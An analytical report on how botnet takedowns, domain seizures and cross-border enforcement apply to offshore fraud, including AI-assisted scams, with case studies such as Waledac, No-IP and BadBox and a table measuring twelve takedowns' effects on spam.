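# What botnet takedowns and cross-border spam enforcement teach about policing offshore AI misuse

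## How offshore fraud works and why borders protect it

In offshore fraud, operators in one country steal from people in another. They often rent their equipment in a third country and move the money through a fourth. Operations range from small crews with laptops to large scam centres. Republican members of the US House Financial Services Committee reported in July 2026 that South-East Asia may have as many as 150 such centres, with up to 300,000 trafficked people working in them. Most of the schemes are old ones in which the operator poses as a bank, a tax office, a supplier, a relative or a suitor, and persuades the victim to send money or give up a password.

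For about twenty years, courts, police forces, consumer agencies and technology companies have tried to stop such operations from a distance. They disable websites and servers, ask foreign police to make arrests, pool complaints and cut off payments. How much these methods can do against fraud rings that use AI depends on what an offshore fraud needs to operate and which country each of those things is in.

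### One fraud, step by step

In December 2025 an employee of a building contractor emailed the finance director of the school district in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, about an unpaid bill for a new high school campus, and said someone would come by to pick up the cheque. That email went from the director's inbox to the trash, probably because thieves had already got into the account and moved it. A second email then came from an address that differed from the real one by a single letter. The sender wrote that nobody was free to collect a cheque, so the district should wire the money. The director wired $3.2 million. Unlike many victims, the district later got most of it back.

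The committee, which recounts the case, gives no location for the thieves. If they worked from abroad, they depended at every step on somebody who could have stopped them:

| Step | What the operators need | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A fake login page to steal the mailbox password; perhaps an AI model to write the messages | The mailbox provider, by blocking the strange login; the AI provider, by closing the account; the state where the seller of the fake page lives |
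| Server | A rented machine to hold the fake page and send mail | The hosting company; the state where the machine stands |
| Domain or telephone line | An address one letter away from the contractor's, or a number that looks local | The registrar or registry; the telephone carrier; the states where those companies operate |
| Message | Delivery to the victim's inbox or telephone | The email provider, carrier or social media platform |
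| Victim | Belief | The victim, by ringing the contractor on a number already on file |
| Payment | A bank transfer, card payment or cryptocurrency transfer | The victim's bank or payment company; the bank that receives the money |
| Cash-out | Accounts in other people's names, then a foreign bank or a cryptocurrency exchange | Those banks and exchanges; the states that license them |

Hosting companies rent out computers that stay connected to the internet, and the company that owns a computer can disconnect it. Each computer has a numerical address. A domain, such as example.com, is a name that stands in for that address. When somebody clicks on a link, their computer looks up the domain in a public directory to find the address. Registrars are companies that sell domain names, and a registry keeps the master list of all names with the same ending, such as .com.

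A site's domain name is separate from the server that hosts it, so an operator who loses a server can rent another and point the old name at it, and every link already in a victim's inbox keeps working. If the operator loses the name, they must buy a new one and send everything out again. A registry can disable a name even when the registrar that sold it ignores complaints, and a court with jurisdiction over the registry can order it to do so.

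Telephone fraud has a comparable weak point, since a foreign caller needs a carrier to bring the call into the victim's country. But fraudsters change channels quickly. In 2021, calls were the first contact in 35 per cent of the fraud attempts that Americans reported. By 2025 their share had fallen to 17 per cent, behind text messages at 23 per cent and email at 21 per cent. The committee credits much of the fall to action against automated calls by regulators, handset makers and carriers, though fraudsters could still use other channels.

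The time to act is shortest at the last stage of the fraud, when the stolen money moves. The first account to receive it often belongs to a money mule, someone who passes funds on for the thieves, sometimes believing the job is honest. Banks can try to hold or reclaim the money while it remains in accounts they can reach, but the committee found that victims often report the fraud too late for that.

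### Cutwail and the division of labour

No single crew has to do all of this itself, and the Cutwail botnet gives an unusually full view of how criminals divide the work. A botnet is a network of infected computers that an operator controls remotely through a command-and-control server, usually without the owners' knowledge. At its height in 2009, Cutwail sent perhaps 46 per cent of the world's spam. *The Underground Economy of Spam* describes how Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues traced 30 of Cutwail's command-and-control servers in 2010 and sent the evidence to the companies that hosted them. The companies shut down more than 20 servers, and some of them gave the researchers access to the servers' contents.

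According to the records, infection began with Pushdo, a loader, which is a small program used only to download other programs. Pushdo contacted a server and downloaded the Cutwail spam software and a list of command-and-control servers. The infected computer then contacted one of the servers on the list and received a message template, target addresses, a dictionary for making up senders' names, and settings for how fast to send. On an average day, about 121,000 internet addresses were active in the botnet, and India had by far the largest share of the machines. In less than four weeks of that summer, mail servers around the world accepted 87.7 billion of the botnet's messages.

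Separate suppliers provided much of this. Only one of the servers ran both Pushdo and Cutwail, so the researchers inferred that most of Cutwail's operators paid other gangs to infect computers for them. On Spamdot.biz, a members-only forum whose contents the researchers copied, 10,000 infections cost roughly $300 to $800, and a million email addresses cost $25 to $50. A botnet that could send 100 million emails a day rented for $10,000 a month. Customers who rented Cutwail got a web page in Russian or English for composing their campaigns, an instruction manual and a support team. The researchers could distinguish nine customers. Most of their campaigns were phishing messages, which imitate a trusted organisation to steal logins. Others sold diplomas, pills or Russian property, or recruited money mules.

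Police who arrest one customer leave the botnet running for the other eight, while a company that disconnects the shared servers interrupts several customers at once. But operators treated lost machines as a routine expense and bought more infections to replace them. Blacklists, which mail servers use to refuse known spammers, caught about three quarters of Cutwail's machines within six hours of their coming online, and forum members complained of botnets that shrank by half in a day. Stone-Gross and colleagues put the gang's profit from spam services at only $1.7 million to $4.2 million over a little more than a year, so the business was cheap to enter and to repair.

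### What a state may forbid and where it may act

Lawyers distinguish between two kinds of jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to apply its law to some conduct, and enforcement jurisdiction is its power to carry out that law through arrests, searches and seizures. International law gives states wide freedom to decide what conduct their laws cover. The United States can make it a crime to defraud an Arkansas school district from another continent, because the harm falls in Arkansas. But a state may not enforce its law in another state's territory unless that state consents or a treaty or settled custom allows it.

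Article 13 of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, whose text the Council of the European Union circulated in October 2025, requires member states to make it a crime to cause someone a loss of property by online deception. Article 22 requires each state to claim jurisdiction over offences on its own territory and permits it to claim jurisdiction over offences against its nationals. But Article 5 gives no state the right to act on another's territory where the other's law reserves that function for its own authorities, and the search powers in Article 28 cover only computers and data in the searching state's territory.

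An American prosecutor may charge a foreign thief by name and still have no power to send an officer to the thief's flat or seize a server from a data centre in a third country. Breaking into the server over the internet can also violate that country's sovereignty, even when the purpose is to trace or stop a cyberattack, according to a module for university lecturers from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

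States have begun to loosen the rule for stored data. Norway's Supreme Court let police who were searching a music company's premises in Norway download its files from servers abroad, using access credentials the company had supplied. But that company was in Norway, within reach of the police, and the court's reasoning is of little use against an operator with no office, staff or assets in the victim's country.

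Civil agencies face the same obstacle. The Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency in the United States, described it to Congress in *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). To gather evidence abroad, the agency may have to hire foreign lawyers and petition a foreign court, which can refuse. Some countries allow no evidence-gathering until a lawsuit is under way, and many will not enforce a judgment that includes civil penalties. The agency adds that a civil suit will not always deter someone who is already willing to commit crimes.

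Authorities therefore look for whatever part of the chain is in their own country, such as a registry, a carrier or a bank. They have to ask another government for help with the rest, and the response depends on that government's law, resources and goodwill.

### What AI adds

AI has changed the message more than any other step. An operator can now clone a voice from a recording, alter a face on video and write fluently in a language that nobody in the crew speaks. The spelling mistakes that consumer agencies taught people to look for are disappearing. The committee also repeats a security vendor's figure that AI-written phishing emails draw more than four times as many clicks as human-written ones. The figure deserves some caution because security vendors sell protection against these emails.

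The FBI's annual report on internet crime, as summarised in SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), describes how these abilities combine. In investment fraud, chat software carries on thousands of personal conversations at once, each for weeks or months. In frauds like the one in Pine Bluff, which investigators call business email compromise, a telephone call in the chief executive's cloned voice now sometimes follows the forged email and confirms the instruction to pay. A cloned voice makes an incoming call worthless as proof, but it does not let the thief answer the contractor's own telephone. SecureWorld, a trade publication, therefore seems to go too far in concluding that even calling back on a known number is no longer a reliable check.

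Fraudsters can also use language models earlier in the scheme, and less visibly, to search stolen mail. Whoever robbed the Pine Bluff district probably had to read through the finance director's mail and notice the one message about a very large bill. A language model can do that reading across thousands of stolen mailboxes and pick out the unpaid invoices, the names of the people who approve them and how those people write. A crew that once had time to find only a few good targets can then find many more.

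AI leaves the rest of the chain unchanged. The thieves still need a lookalike address, somewhere to host it, and an account to receive the money, and the law of enforcement jurisdiction is the same whether a person or a program wrote the email. The Pine Bluff deception relied on one altered letter, which requires no AI. But an operator who uses a commercial model depends on a new supplier, the company that runs it, which can watch for abuse and close the account. Open-weight models remove that dependence, because anyone can download their files and run them without the developer's continuing involvement.

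### What the loss figures measure

Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, up from a little over $12 billion the year before. They filed 3 million reports with the FTC and the bodies that share complaints with it. Investment scams made up about half of the 2025 losses. Imposter scams, in which the fraudster pretends to be an official, a business or someone the victim knows, were the most common kind, with more than a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses. The FTC attributes the steep rise since 2020 largely to people who lost $100,000 or more, so a fairly small group of victims has a large effect on the total.

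The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) separately recorded $20.9 billion in losses from all internet crime in 2025, of which about $17.7 billion came from fraud. Business email compromise accounted for $3 billion and the impersonation of government officials for $798 million. Adding these figures to the FTC's would count some losses twice, because IC3 is one of the sources for the FTC's database. Neither agency's headline total separates foreign operators from domestic ones.

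Most victims never report the fraud. The FTC has estimated that the true cost for 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion, roughly sixteen times what people reported that year. The committee compares this figure with reported losses for 2025, but the FTC had published no such estimate for 2025. The calculation assumes that victims report 2 per cent of frauds below $1,000 and 7 per cent of those above. At a 7 per cent reporting rate, actual losses are about fourteen times reported losses. If people who lose large sums report twice as often, the estimate falls by nearly half. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, used the FBI's data and reached $148.2 billion for 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Because these estimates are so sensitive to their assumptions, they establish little more than that real losses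 are many times the reported ones.

The part due to AI is even harder to isolate. For 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time and found 22,364, with $893 million in losses. It could count only cases in which the victim noticed AI and mentioned it. Those cases accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud and a little over $30 million of the $3 billion lost to business email compromise. SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor. It probably is one for losses from frauds in which AI played some part, since good forgeries go unnoticed, but the losses AI caused could be lower because some of those victims would have lost their money to an ordinary email or a human caller. The Consumer Federation's figure of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud appears to rest on the same victims' guesses, because it is almost exactly seven times the FBI's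 $893 million, and the federation's overall total exceeds the FBI's by the same factor.

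## How courts take away domains and servers

The Pine Bluff thieves needed a domain for their lookalike address. A company harmed by an operation like theirs can ask a US federal court to take away the domain without knowing who the operators are. The company sues them as "John Does", the American courts' name for unidentified defendants, and the judge orders registries, registrars or hosting companies to act. This is a seizure, a kind of takedown in which a court order transfers control of domains, servers or money. Other takedowns, such as the one against Cutwail, depend on companies agreeing to disconnect a customer.

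### Waledac, the founding case

On 22 February 2010, Microsoft sued 27 John Does in the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia. They ran Waledac, a botnet that the company believed could send 1.5 billion spam emails a day. Judge Leonie Brinkema held a private hearing the same day and ordered VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, to disable the domains behind the botnet, the ABA Journal reported. The order covered 277 domains. The court kept the lawsuit and the order secret so that Microsoft could cut the operators off before they set up new connections, according to Fox News' *Microsoft to Deactivate Botnet Army*.

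A judge who grants an ex parte order, as Brinkema did, acts before the defendants know of the case or can answer. Defendants normally have a right to notice, but botnet operators who are warned can move the botnet and destroy evidence, according to 2011 slides in ICANN's *DNS Abuse*. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to issue a temporary restraining order without notice if the applicant would otherwise suffer immediate and irreparable harm.

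Waledac's infected computers could also pass commands directly to one another, so Microsoft and outside researchers had to disrupt those connections by technical means. Three days into the operation, Cranton (2010), a Microsoft lawyer, warned that it had not cleaned any of the infected computers.

The court gave the domains' owners until 8 March to object. No defendant came forward, although Microsoft showed the court that they knew about the case. They had tried to flood the systems of Microsoft's law firm with traffic and had threatened a researcher. On 27 October the court entered a default judgment, which is a ruling against a defendant who fails to respond. The judgment permanently transferred 276 domains to Microsoft, according to the company's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010).

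### From investigation to judgment

Later cases have followed much the same course. Investigators first map the domains and IP addresses the operators use. This takes time because they have to be thorough, since a partial seizure leaves the operators with working servers. Before filing, Microsoft also checks with governments and other companies that it will not disrupt another investigation, as Hogan-Burney and Ramsey explain in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (2023). Hogan-Burney was a manager at Microsoft and Ramsey a litigator, and they wrote the article to defend the company's lawsuits.

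The court stage can then move quickly. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a web page that serves as formal notice to the defendants, lists the filings in a case against the operators of two malware tools. On 10 June 2026 the company filed a sealed complaint in Miami against five John Does. It also asked the court for permission to keep the case secret, notify the defendants electronically and start demanding records from third parties at once. The court granted all these requests the next day and issued a temporary restraining order. Two weeks later Microsoft made the case public, and on 7 July the court replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the lawsuit ends.

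A similar order against BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices, shows what recipients have to do. Google had sued 25 John Does. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) gave registries three business days to unlock each listed domain and move it to a registrar of Google's choice. If the existing registrar would not help, the registry had to make the change itself within five business days. The court also asked hosting companies to disable the servers, preserve their contents and give Google the customers' contact and billing details. They were not to tell the customers until they had finished. Companies try to carry out all the steps together because operators who notice one loss can use whatever they have left to direct infected computers to a new address.

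The new owner of a seized domain usually points it at a sinkhole, a server run by defenders. Infected computers then contact the sinkhole for instructions, revealing addresses that internet providers can use to warn the computers' owners. When Microsoft and its partners seized about 2,300 domains belonging to the password-stealing service Lumma Stealer in 2025, they redirected more than 1,300 of them to sinkholes. If a seized domain led to a fake login page, new visitors can no longer reach the page, but the thieves keep the passwords they have already collected.

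The defendants receive notice only after this. They rarely give a true postal address, so the judge in the BadBox case allowed Google to notify them by email and on a website, reasoning that people who commit crimes online are most likely to see a message there. Microsoft's notice to the Amadey and StealC defendants gave them 21 days from service to respond. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey describe months of further work in each case, during which Microsoft uses subpoenas to find more contact details and writes to the defendants repeatedly, in their own language if it knows what that is.

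Defendants rarely answer these suits, so most end in a default judgment, as Waledac did. In a suit against Thallium, a North Korean hacking group, a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment and permanent injunction in November 2020. Nobody objected, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia adopted the recommendation in its *Order* (2021).

A permanent injunction does not stop people abroad from buying new domains. Three defendants in Vietnam, who had created hundreds of millions of fraudulent Microsoft email accounts, rebuilt their operation in violation of an injunction. Microsoft had to obtain a supplementary injunction, according to Cahill (2024), the law firm that represented it. Google must also go back to the judge to add newly discovered domains to the BadBox order.

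Some courts have shortened this step by appointing a court monitor, who can approve later seizures without a new lawsuit. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* mentions monitors mainly in cases against hackers who work for governments. One served in a Russian case until March 2025 and another in a Chinese case until June 2025. Microsoft also runs the Statutory Automated Disruption program, which tracks new criminal domains and servers and speeds up their removal. It has added Lumma Stealer to the program and is adding its findings on Amadey and StealC. Its account of the Amadey-StealC case does not explain what part, if any, a judge plays in each removal.

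### What a company has to prove

In the BadBox case, the judge applied the usual four-part test for emergency relief. Google had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that it was likely to win or had at least raised a substantial question, that the order would spare it more hardship than it would cause the defendants, and that the public would benefit. Harm is irreparable when money cannot make up for it. Google had lost money as well as reputation, but the judge accepted that the defendants would probably never pay damages. The order would cause the defendants no legitimate hardship, since nobody has a legitimate interest in running a botnet.

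A company needs a legal claim of its own to be likely to win, and most plaintiffs bring several. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers computer intrusion. Google relied on its provisions against sending code that intentionally damages a computer and against unauthorised access with intent to defraud, and showed losses above $5,000 in a year. Trademark law covers operators who deceive customers by using a company's name or logo. This may be the most useful claim against impersonation fraud, because a bank whose name appears on a fake login page can bring it even if nobody has broken into its computers. Plaintiffs often add older property claims, such as trespass to chattels (interfering with somebody's movable property).

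The Fox Tempest case of May 2026 involved nearly all of these. Fox Tempest sold a code-signing service that made malware look like legitimate software. Windows treats a program as trustworthy if it carries a certificate of authenticity. The group used forged identity documents and shell companies to open more than 580 Microsoft accounts, through which it obtained genuine certificates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool* (2026) reports that buyers paid between $5,000 and $9,500. Some buyers disguised their malware as a Microsoft Teams installer.

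Microsoft sued in New York on 5 May and got a temporary order three days later. The court granted a preliminary injunction on 22 May, and Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026) summarises the opinion. The judge found that Microsoft would probably succeed on its computer intrusion, trademark, racketeering and state-law claims, and that the scheme threatened irreparable harm to the company's reputation, its customers and the public. The judge also considered that Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025 and the group had carried on. Microsoft could close accounts on its own systems, but it needed the court's help with a domain held at the registrar GoDaddy and with virtual machines, which are rented computers simulated in software, at the hosting company Cloudzy. An AI company could make the same argument if it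 kept closing a fraud ring's accounts and the ring kept returning under new names.

### Racketeering law and Amadey-StealC

Amadey gives criminals access to a computer, and StealC then takes the passwords stored on it. Different developers made the two tools, and Microsoft would once have sued over each one separately. But its investigators, who used AI to analyse the code, found that both relied on the same infrastructure. The company therefore treated them as a single conspiracy under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law aimed at organised crime that also allows private lawsuits. Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* says the operation disrupted more than 200 command-and-control servers. It was part of a wider police action led by Europol, the European Union's police agency.

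Google had already brought civil racketeering claims against the operators of the Glupteba botnet (SDNY Blog, *Judge Cote Grants Google a TRO Against Operators of Malicious Botnet*) and against BadBox. The plaintiff has to show that the defendants formed an enterprise with a common purpose and committed a pattern of certain crimes that injured the plaintiff's business or property. In the BadBox case, one group ran the servers, another installed malware on devices before sale, and two more produced fraudulent apps and games. The judge found an enterprise because the groups shared infrastructure and worked towards the same end.

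Microsoft's case against Amadey and StealC stretches this idea further. Microsoft acknowledges that the people behind such tools may never deal with each other directly. A defence lawyer would argue that two sellers who use the same servers are no more a criminal enterprise than two shops with the same landlord. Microsoft could reply that the tools are designed to work together and that criminals often use them in sequence. That seems a reasonable basis for emergency relief, but if no defendant appears, the theory will become a precedent without any court hearing the other side.

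### Why a US court can reach a .com domain

A court needs power over the defendants and over someone who can carry out its orders. American judges can establish power over the defendants fairly easily. In the BadBox case, a New York court claimed jurisdiction over people it could not name because they had infected computers in New York and sent commands to them, but that ruling alone would not have disabled the botnet.

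The second kind of power comes through the registry. VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, is an American company, so a US court can order it to disable a .com name worldwide, wherever the operator lives. No American official has to act on foreign soil, so the limits on enforcement jurisdiction do not prevent this. A US court can also act against names with other endings through an American registrar. The Fox Tempest website had a name ending in .cloud, and the court directed its order to GoDaddy.

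Lawyers have questioned whether a temporary restraining order can bind a registry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that Rule 65 limits such orders to the parties, their agents and people acting in concert with them, and a registry is none of these. The BadBox judge relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their jurisdiction effective, and merely requested help from hosting companies. Other judges have gone further. When Microsoft sued the operators of the Trickbot botnet in 2020, the court ordered data centres and hosts in six states to disable the listed servers (Lubin and Marinotti, 2021, *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated*).

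A US court order is only a request in other countries. Many countries have their own domain endings, such as .ru for Russia, and a registry in Moscow has no duty to obey a judge in Virginia. Foreign hosting companies have no such duty either, and Hogan-Burney and Ramsey acknowledge that they generally want instructions from their own government. Some cooperate anyway, including Cloudzy, a Dubai company that helped disable hundreds of Fox Tempest's virtual machines. The operators of Necurs, a botnet that had infected nine million computers, used a formula to generate new domain names. Microsoft worked out the formula and blocked six million future names, but the operation spanned 35 countries and the court order covered only the American part.

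Seizing a domain also leaves an operator's other connections intact. Fox Tempest sold its service through a channel on the messaging app Telegram, and Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* reports that the group tried to move its customers to another signing service after the seizure. Operators who can still reach their customers can send them a new address. Botnets with peer-to-peer control, in which infected computers relay commands to one another as Waledac's did, can survive the loss of every domain. A domain seizure also doesn't affect an open-weight AI model on an operator's own computer.

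### Criminal warrants and the Coreflood order

Prosecutors can seize domains and servers too, usually with a criminal warrant. They must show a judge probable cause to believe that the property is evidence of a crime or was used to commit one. They do not have to prove irreparable harm, and they can also have the operators arrested. A company cannot search property or arrest anyone, but it can choose its own targets and file when it is ready.

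In April 2011 the US government combined the two procedures against Coreflood, a botnet that recorded keystrokes to steal banking details. The Department of Justice announced that the government had obtained criminal warrants for five servers and 29 domains and filed a civil complaint against 13 John Does. The malware kept collecting information even when no server replied, so the court let the government set up substitute servers that answered infected computers with a command to stop the program. Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted, so the substitute servers had to keep sending the command.

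A sinkhole can simply receive connections from infected computers, but these servers also sent instructions to machines belonging to innocent people, and the U.S. government accepted several limits. The servers sent the command only to computers in the United States, and owners could opt out. The *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) stated that officials received no content from the computers and would remove the malware only with an owner's written consent. The FBI gave foreign police the addresses of infected computers in their countries, and Estonia seized several older servers at American request. The government later used substitute servers against two more botnets, GameOver Zeus and Dridex.

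The government seeks this kind of order under statutes that allow injunctions against fraud and illegal interception. Prosecutors used these statutes again in 2017 against Peter Levashov (U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, *Preliminary Injunction*, 2017). Private companies can sue over a wider set of wrongs, including trademark infringement.

More recently, the FBI has used search warrants to change victims' computers directly. In April 2021, a Texas court allowed it to delete programs that intruders had left on privately owned mail servers, without the owners' knowledge or consent. Legal scholars disagree about how far this power should go. *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment* (Zeitlin, 2015) argued that the government could do more on infected computers than it had so far without conducting a search or seizure under the Fourth Amendment. *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow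 U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (Edgar, 2024) welcomed the results of two later operations but called the legal theory behind them frightening. Seizing a criminal's domain is much less intrusive because it doesn't require altering victims' computers.

### What went wrong at No-IP

Seizing a domain can still do a great deal of harm if criminals share it with other people. No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gives customers a fixed name, or hostname, for an internet connection whose numerical address keeps changing. People use it to reach a home computer or check a security camera while away. Each customer has a separate hostname, but huge numbers of these belong to the same few domains.

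On 19 June 2014 Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for an ex parte order over 23 of those domains. It wanted to block 18,472 hostnames that it linked to malware and let all other traffic through, according to CRN's *Timeline Of Events In Microsoft's Malware-Related Seizure of No-IP's Domains*. The suit named two foreign men and Vitalwerks, which Microsoft accused of negligence. Microsoft assured the judge that legitimate activity would continue without disruption, according to a passage of its brief that a reader posted at the SANS Internet Storm Center. The judge granted the order on 26 June.

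When Microsoft took over the domains on 30 June, its servers could not handle No-IP's billions of daily queries. Nearly 5 million hostnames stopped working, and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). Microsoft had wanted to block fewer than one hostname for every 250 that stopped working. The next morning, Microsoft announced that it had restored all service, but No-IP disputed this. No-IP got its last domain back on 3 July. In the settlement, Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not been knowingly involved with the malware.

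No-IP says Microsoft had never reported the abuse to it, and that an email or phone call would have been enough to get the hostnames removed. That may be optimistic, given how many criminals used the service. But it is hard to answer EFF's main criticism, that Microsoft had no good reason to keep the case secret from No-IP, even though it had a reason to keep it secret from the malware's operators. No-IP could have told the judge how many innocent customers it had and whether Microsoft's servers could handle them.

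### How well the safeguards work

Lubin and Marinotti, both law professors, think the problem goes well beyond one bad case. They argue that temporary orders are meant to preserve the status quo until a trial, but in these cases the order is the whole purpose of the lawsuit. Judges hear only from the plaintiff and have little technical knowledge for checking a list of addresses. They also argue that Congress and the government have let a private company make public policy by leaving botnet takedowns to Microsoft.

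Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that lawsuits ordinarily end in default judgments when defendants don't appear, and that these defendants receive repeated notice and can appear at any time. This is a fair answer with respect to the botnet operators. Waledac's operators had time to attack the law firm, so they could have hired lawyers to contest the case. But notice to the operators doesn't help a No-IP customer whose camera has stopped working and who is not a party to the case.

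They also say that federal judges regularly handle complicated technical evidence, for instance in patent cases. But a patent judge normally hears from experts on both sides. In an ex parte hearing, the judge depends on the plaintiff's lawyers to volunteer the weaknesses in their own case, which did not work in the No-IP case.

A plaintiff must usually post a bond to compensate anyone the order wrongly restrains. In Microsoft's botnet cases, the bonds ranged from $50,000 to $250,000, which Lubin and Marinotti call absurdly low. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey consider the sums adequate for infrastructure that only criminals use, but the judge has to rely on the plaintiff's word that only criminals use it. Even a $250,000 bond would have come to about 14 cents for each of the 1.8 million websites and devices that No-IP's customers lost.

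Microsoft says it learned from No-IP and now consults hosting companies and other providers before it acts, although in fast-moving cases a provider may receive the court order before any consultation. Consultation is probably the most valuable of the safeguards, but it depends on Microsoft's judgement about whom to trust. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey still maintain that the provider in the No-IP case seemed to have become complicit, which made it impossible to contact. That claim is hard to reconcile with the settlement Microsoft signed in 2014.

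Court orders now include some protections. In the BadBox injunction, the court asked hosts to move any innocent customer's material to a new domain and put the customer in touch with Google's lawyers. When a court appoints a monitor, someone other than the plaintiff checks later seizures, but Microsoft's list of cases does not show whether a monitor has ever refused a request.

As for private companies acting as enforcers, Hogan-Burney and Ramsey see nothing unusual in a victim going to court, and it would be odd to deny Microsoft a right that other victims have. But few victims can afford the investigations, expert statements and lawyers. *Civil Takedowns*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that only a few wealthy firms bring these cases. The choice of targets therefore depends largely on which crimes hurt those firms. A school district or a pensioner who has lost money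 to an impersonator has little chance of obtaining a takedown order alone.

CSIS proposes a specialised court with standard forms of evidence, which would make quick, reversible measures easier to obtain and require stronger proof for permanent ones. This would help smaller plaintiffs and might make judges more consistent, but it would not by itself give the judge a second source of information. Lubin and Marinotti suggest appointing independent experts to advise the court, or at least letting the affected hosting companies take part. This may not be worth the effort for a domain that criminals registered for a single fraud, because few innocent people could suffer. But when a service has millions of customers, a confidential hearing with the provider would take a day or two and could prevent another case like No-IP.

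## What takedowns have achieved, as measured

A judge who grants a seizure order has to predict that it will benefit the public. Researchers have since checked that prediction for several groups of takedowns, mostly by counting spam or attacks before and after.

A takedown can shut down a criminal service for a time, reduce the harm to victims, make customers stop trusting the service, or persuade its operators to leave the business. The number of seized domains doesn't measure any of these outcomes, and one can happen without another. For example, a service may lose most of its customers even if it is back online the next day, and victims may be no better off after a service closes permanently if its customers move to a rival.

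### Twelve takedowns and ten years of spam

The longest record concerns spam. *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) examined 127 billion spam messages that reached a spam trap over ten years, and matched the senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries. A spam trap is an internet domain whose email addresses nobody has ever published or used, so everything sent to it is spam.

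Their measure, "wickedness", is the number of addresses on a provider's network that sent spam, divided by the provider's number of customers. If 500 addresses send spam from a provider with a million customers, its wickedness is 0.05 per cent. Dividing by customers allows comparison between small and large providers, and keeps a provider from looking worse just because it gained customers.

Spam levels jump about so much that a simple comparison of the weeks before and after a takedown would be unreliable. At one provider in Pakistan, the figure rose more than 800-fold in a single week in April 2011. The researchers therefore used a regression that predicts each week's level from the week before, and then looked at how far the weeks after a takedown departed from the prediction. In simplified form, the equation is:

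ln W(t) = a × ln W(t − 1) + other factors + c₀B₀ + c₁B₁ + … + c₆B₆ + error

W(t) is the provider's figure in week t, and ln is the natural logarithm. B₀ equals 1 in the week of the takedown and 0 otherwise, B₁ equals 1 only in the following week, and so on. The other factors include national income, spam levels at nearby providers and the provider's position in the network.

Because the equation uses logarithms, a coefficient c corresponds to a percentage change of e^c − 1. To get the change over the whole period, the researchers summed the weekly coefficients, counting statistically insignificant ones as zero, and converted the total the same way. Adding them makes sense because a was between 0.976 and 0.994, so nearly all of one week's fall carried over into the next and each later coefficient describes a further change.

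Rustock was the largest spam botnet of its day when Microsoft and its partners disabled it in March 2011. The number of spam-sending addresses per customer fell by 20.2 per cent in the first week. Over six weeks the net fall was 13.9 per cent, because the number rose by about 8 per cent after the first week, reversing about a third of the initial drop.

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several spam botnets from its servers. Its internet suppliers cut it off in November 2008. The measured figure fell by 17.4 per cent in the first week (a coefficient of −0.191), but rose by 44.6 per cent over six weeks (summed coefficients of +0.369). The later weeks must therefore have contributed +0.560, a rise of 75 per cent from the first-week level.

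The full list has twelve entries:

| Target | Date | Method | First week | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo | November 2008 | Disconnection | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa | December 2009 | Takeover of control servers | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac | March 2010 | Disconnection | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com | October 2010 | Closed by its owners | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab | October 2010 | Seizure of servers, arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
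| Rustock | March 2011 | Seizure of servers | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood | April 2011 | Disconnection | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos | September 2011 | Disconnection | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos, new version | April 2012 | Disconnection | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp | June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum | July 2012 | Disconnection | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut | January 2013 | Disconnection | −21.7% | +113.8% |

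Six of the twelve takedowns cut spam in the first week, but only three showed a fall over six weeks. The fall was very small for one of those three, Waledac, the case on which Microsoft built its later lawsuits. First-week results did not reliably predict later ones. Spam dropped by almost the same amount at first after the Virut and Rustock takedowns, but six weeks later it was down after Rustock and had more than doubled after Virut. Nadji and colleagues followed three botnets for only two weeks and concluded in favour of domain takedowns, but Edwards and colleagues suspect that the study stopped too early to see the operators recover.

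The 44.6 per cent rise in spam associated with McColo's disconnection may have had other causes, because the weekly coefficients pick up anything unusual that happened at the time, such as a big campaign by an unrelated gang. Three pairs of takedowns came so close together that the model could not separate their effects, so Coreflood's row also includes part of Rustock's effect. Coreflood stole banking details, so a count of spam would miss most of the benefit of its takedown. All the messages came from a single spam trap, which may have attracted only a few unsophisticated gangs.

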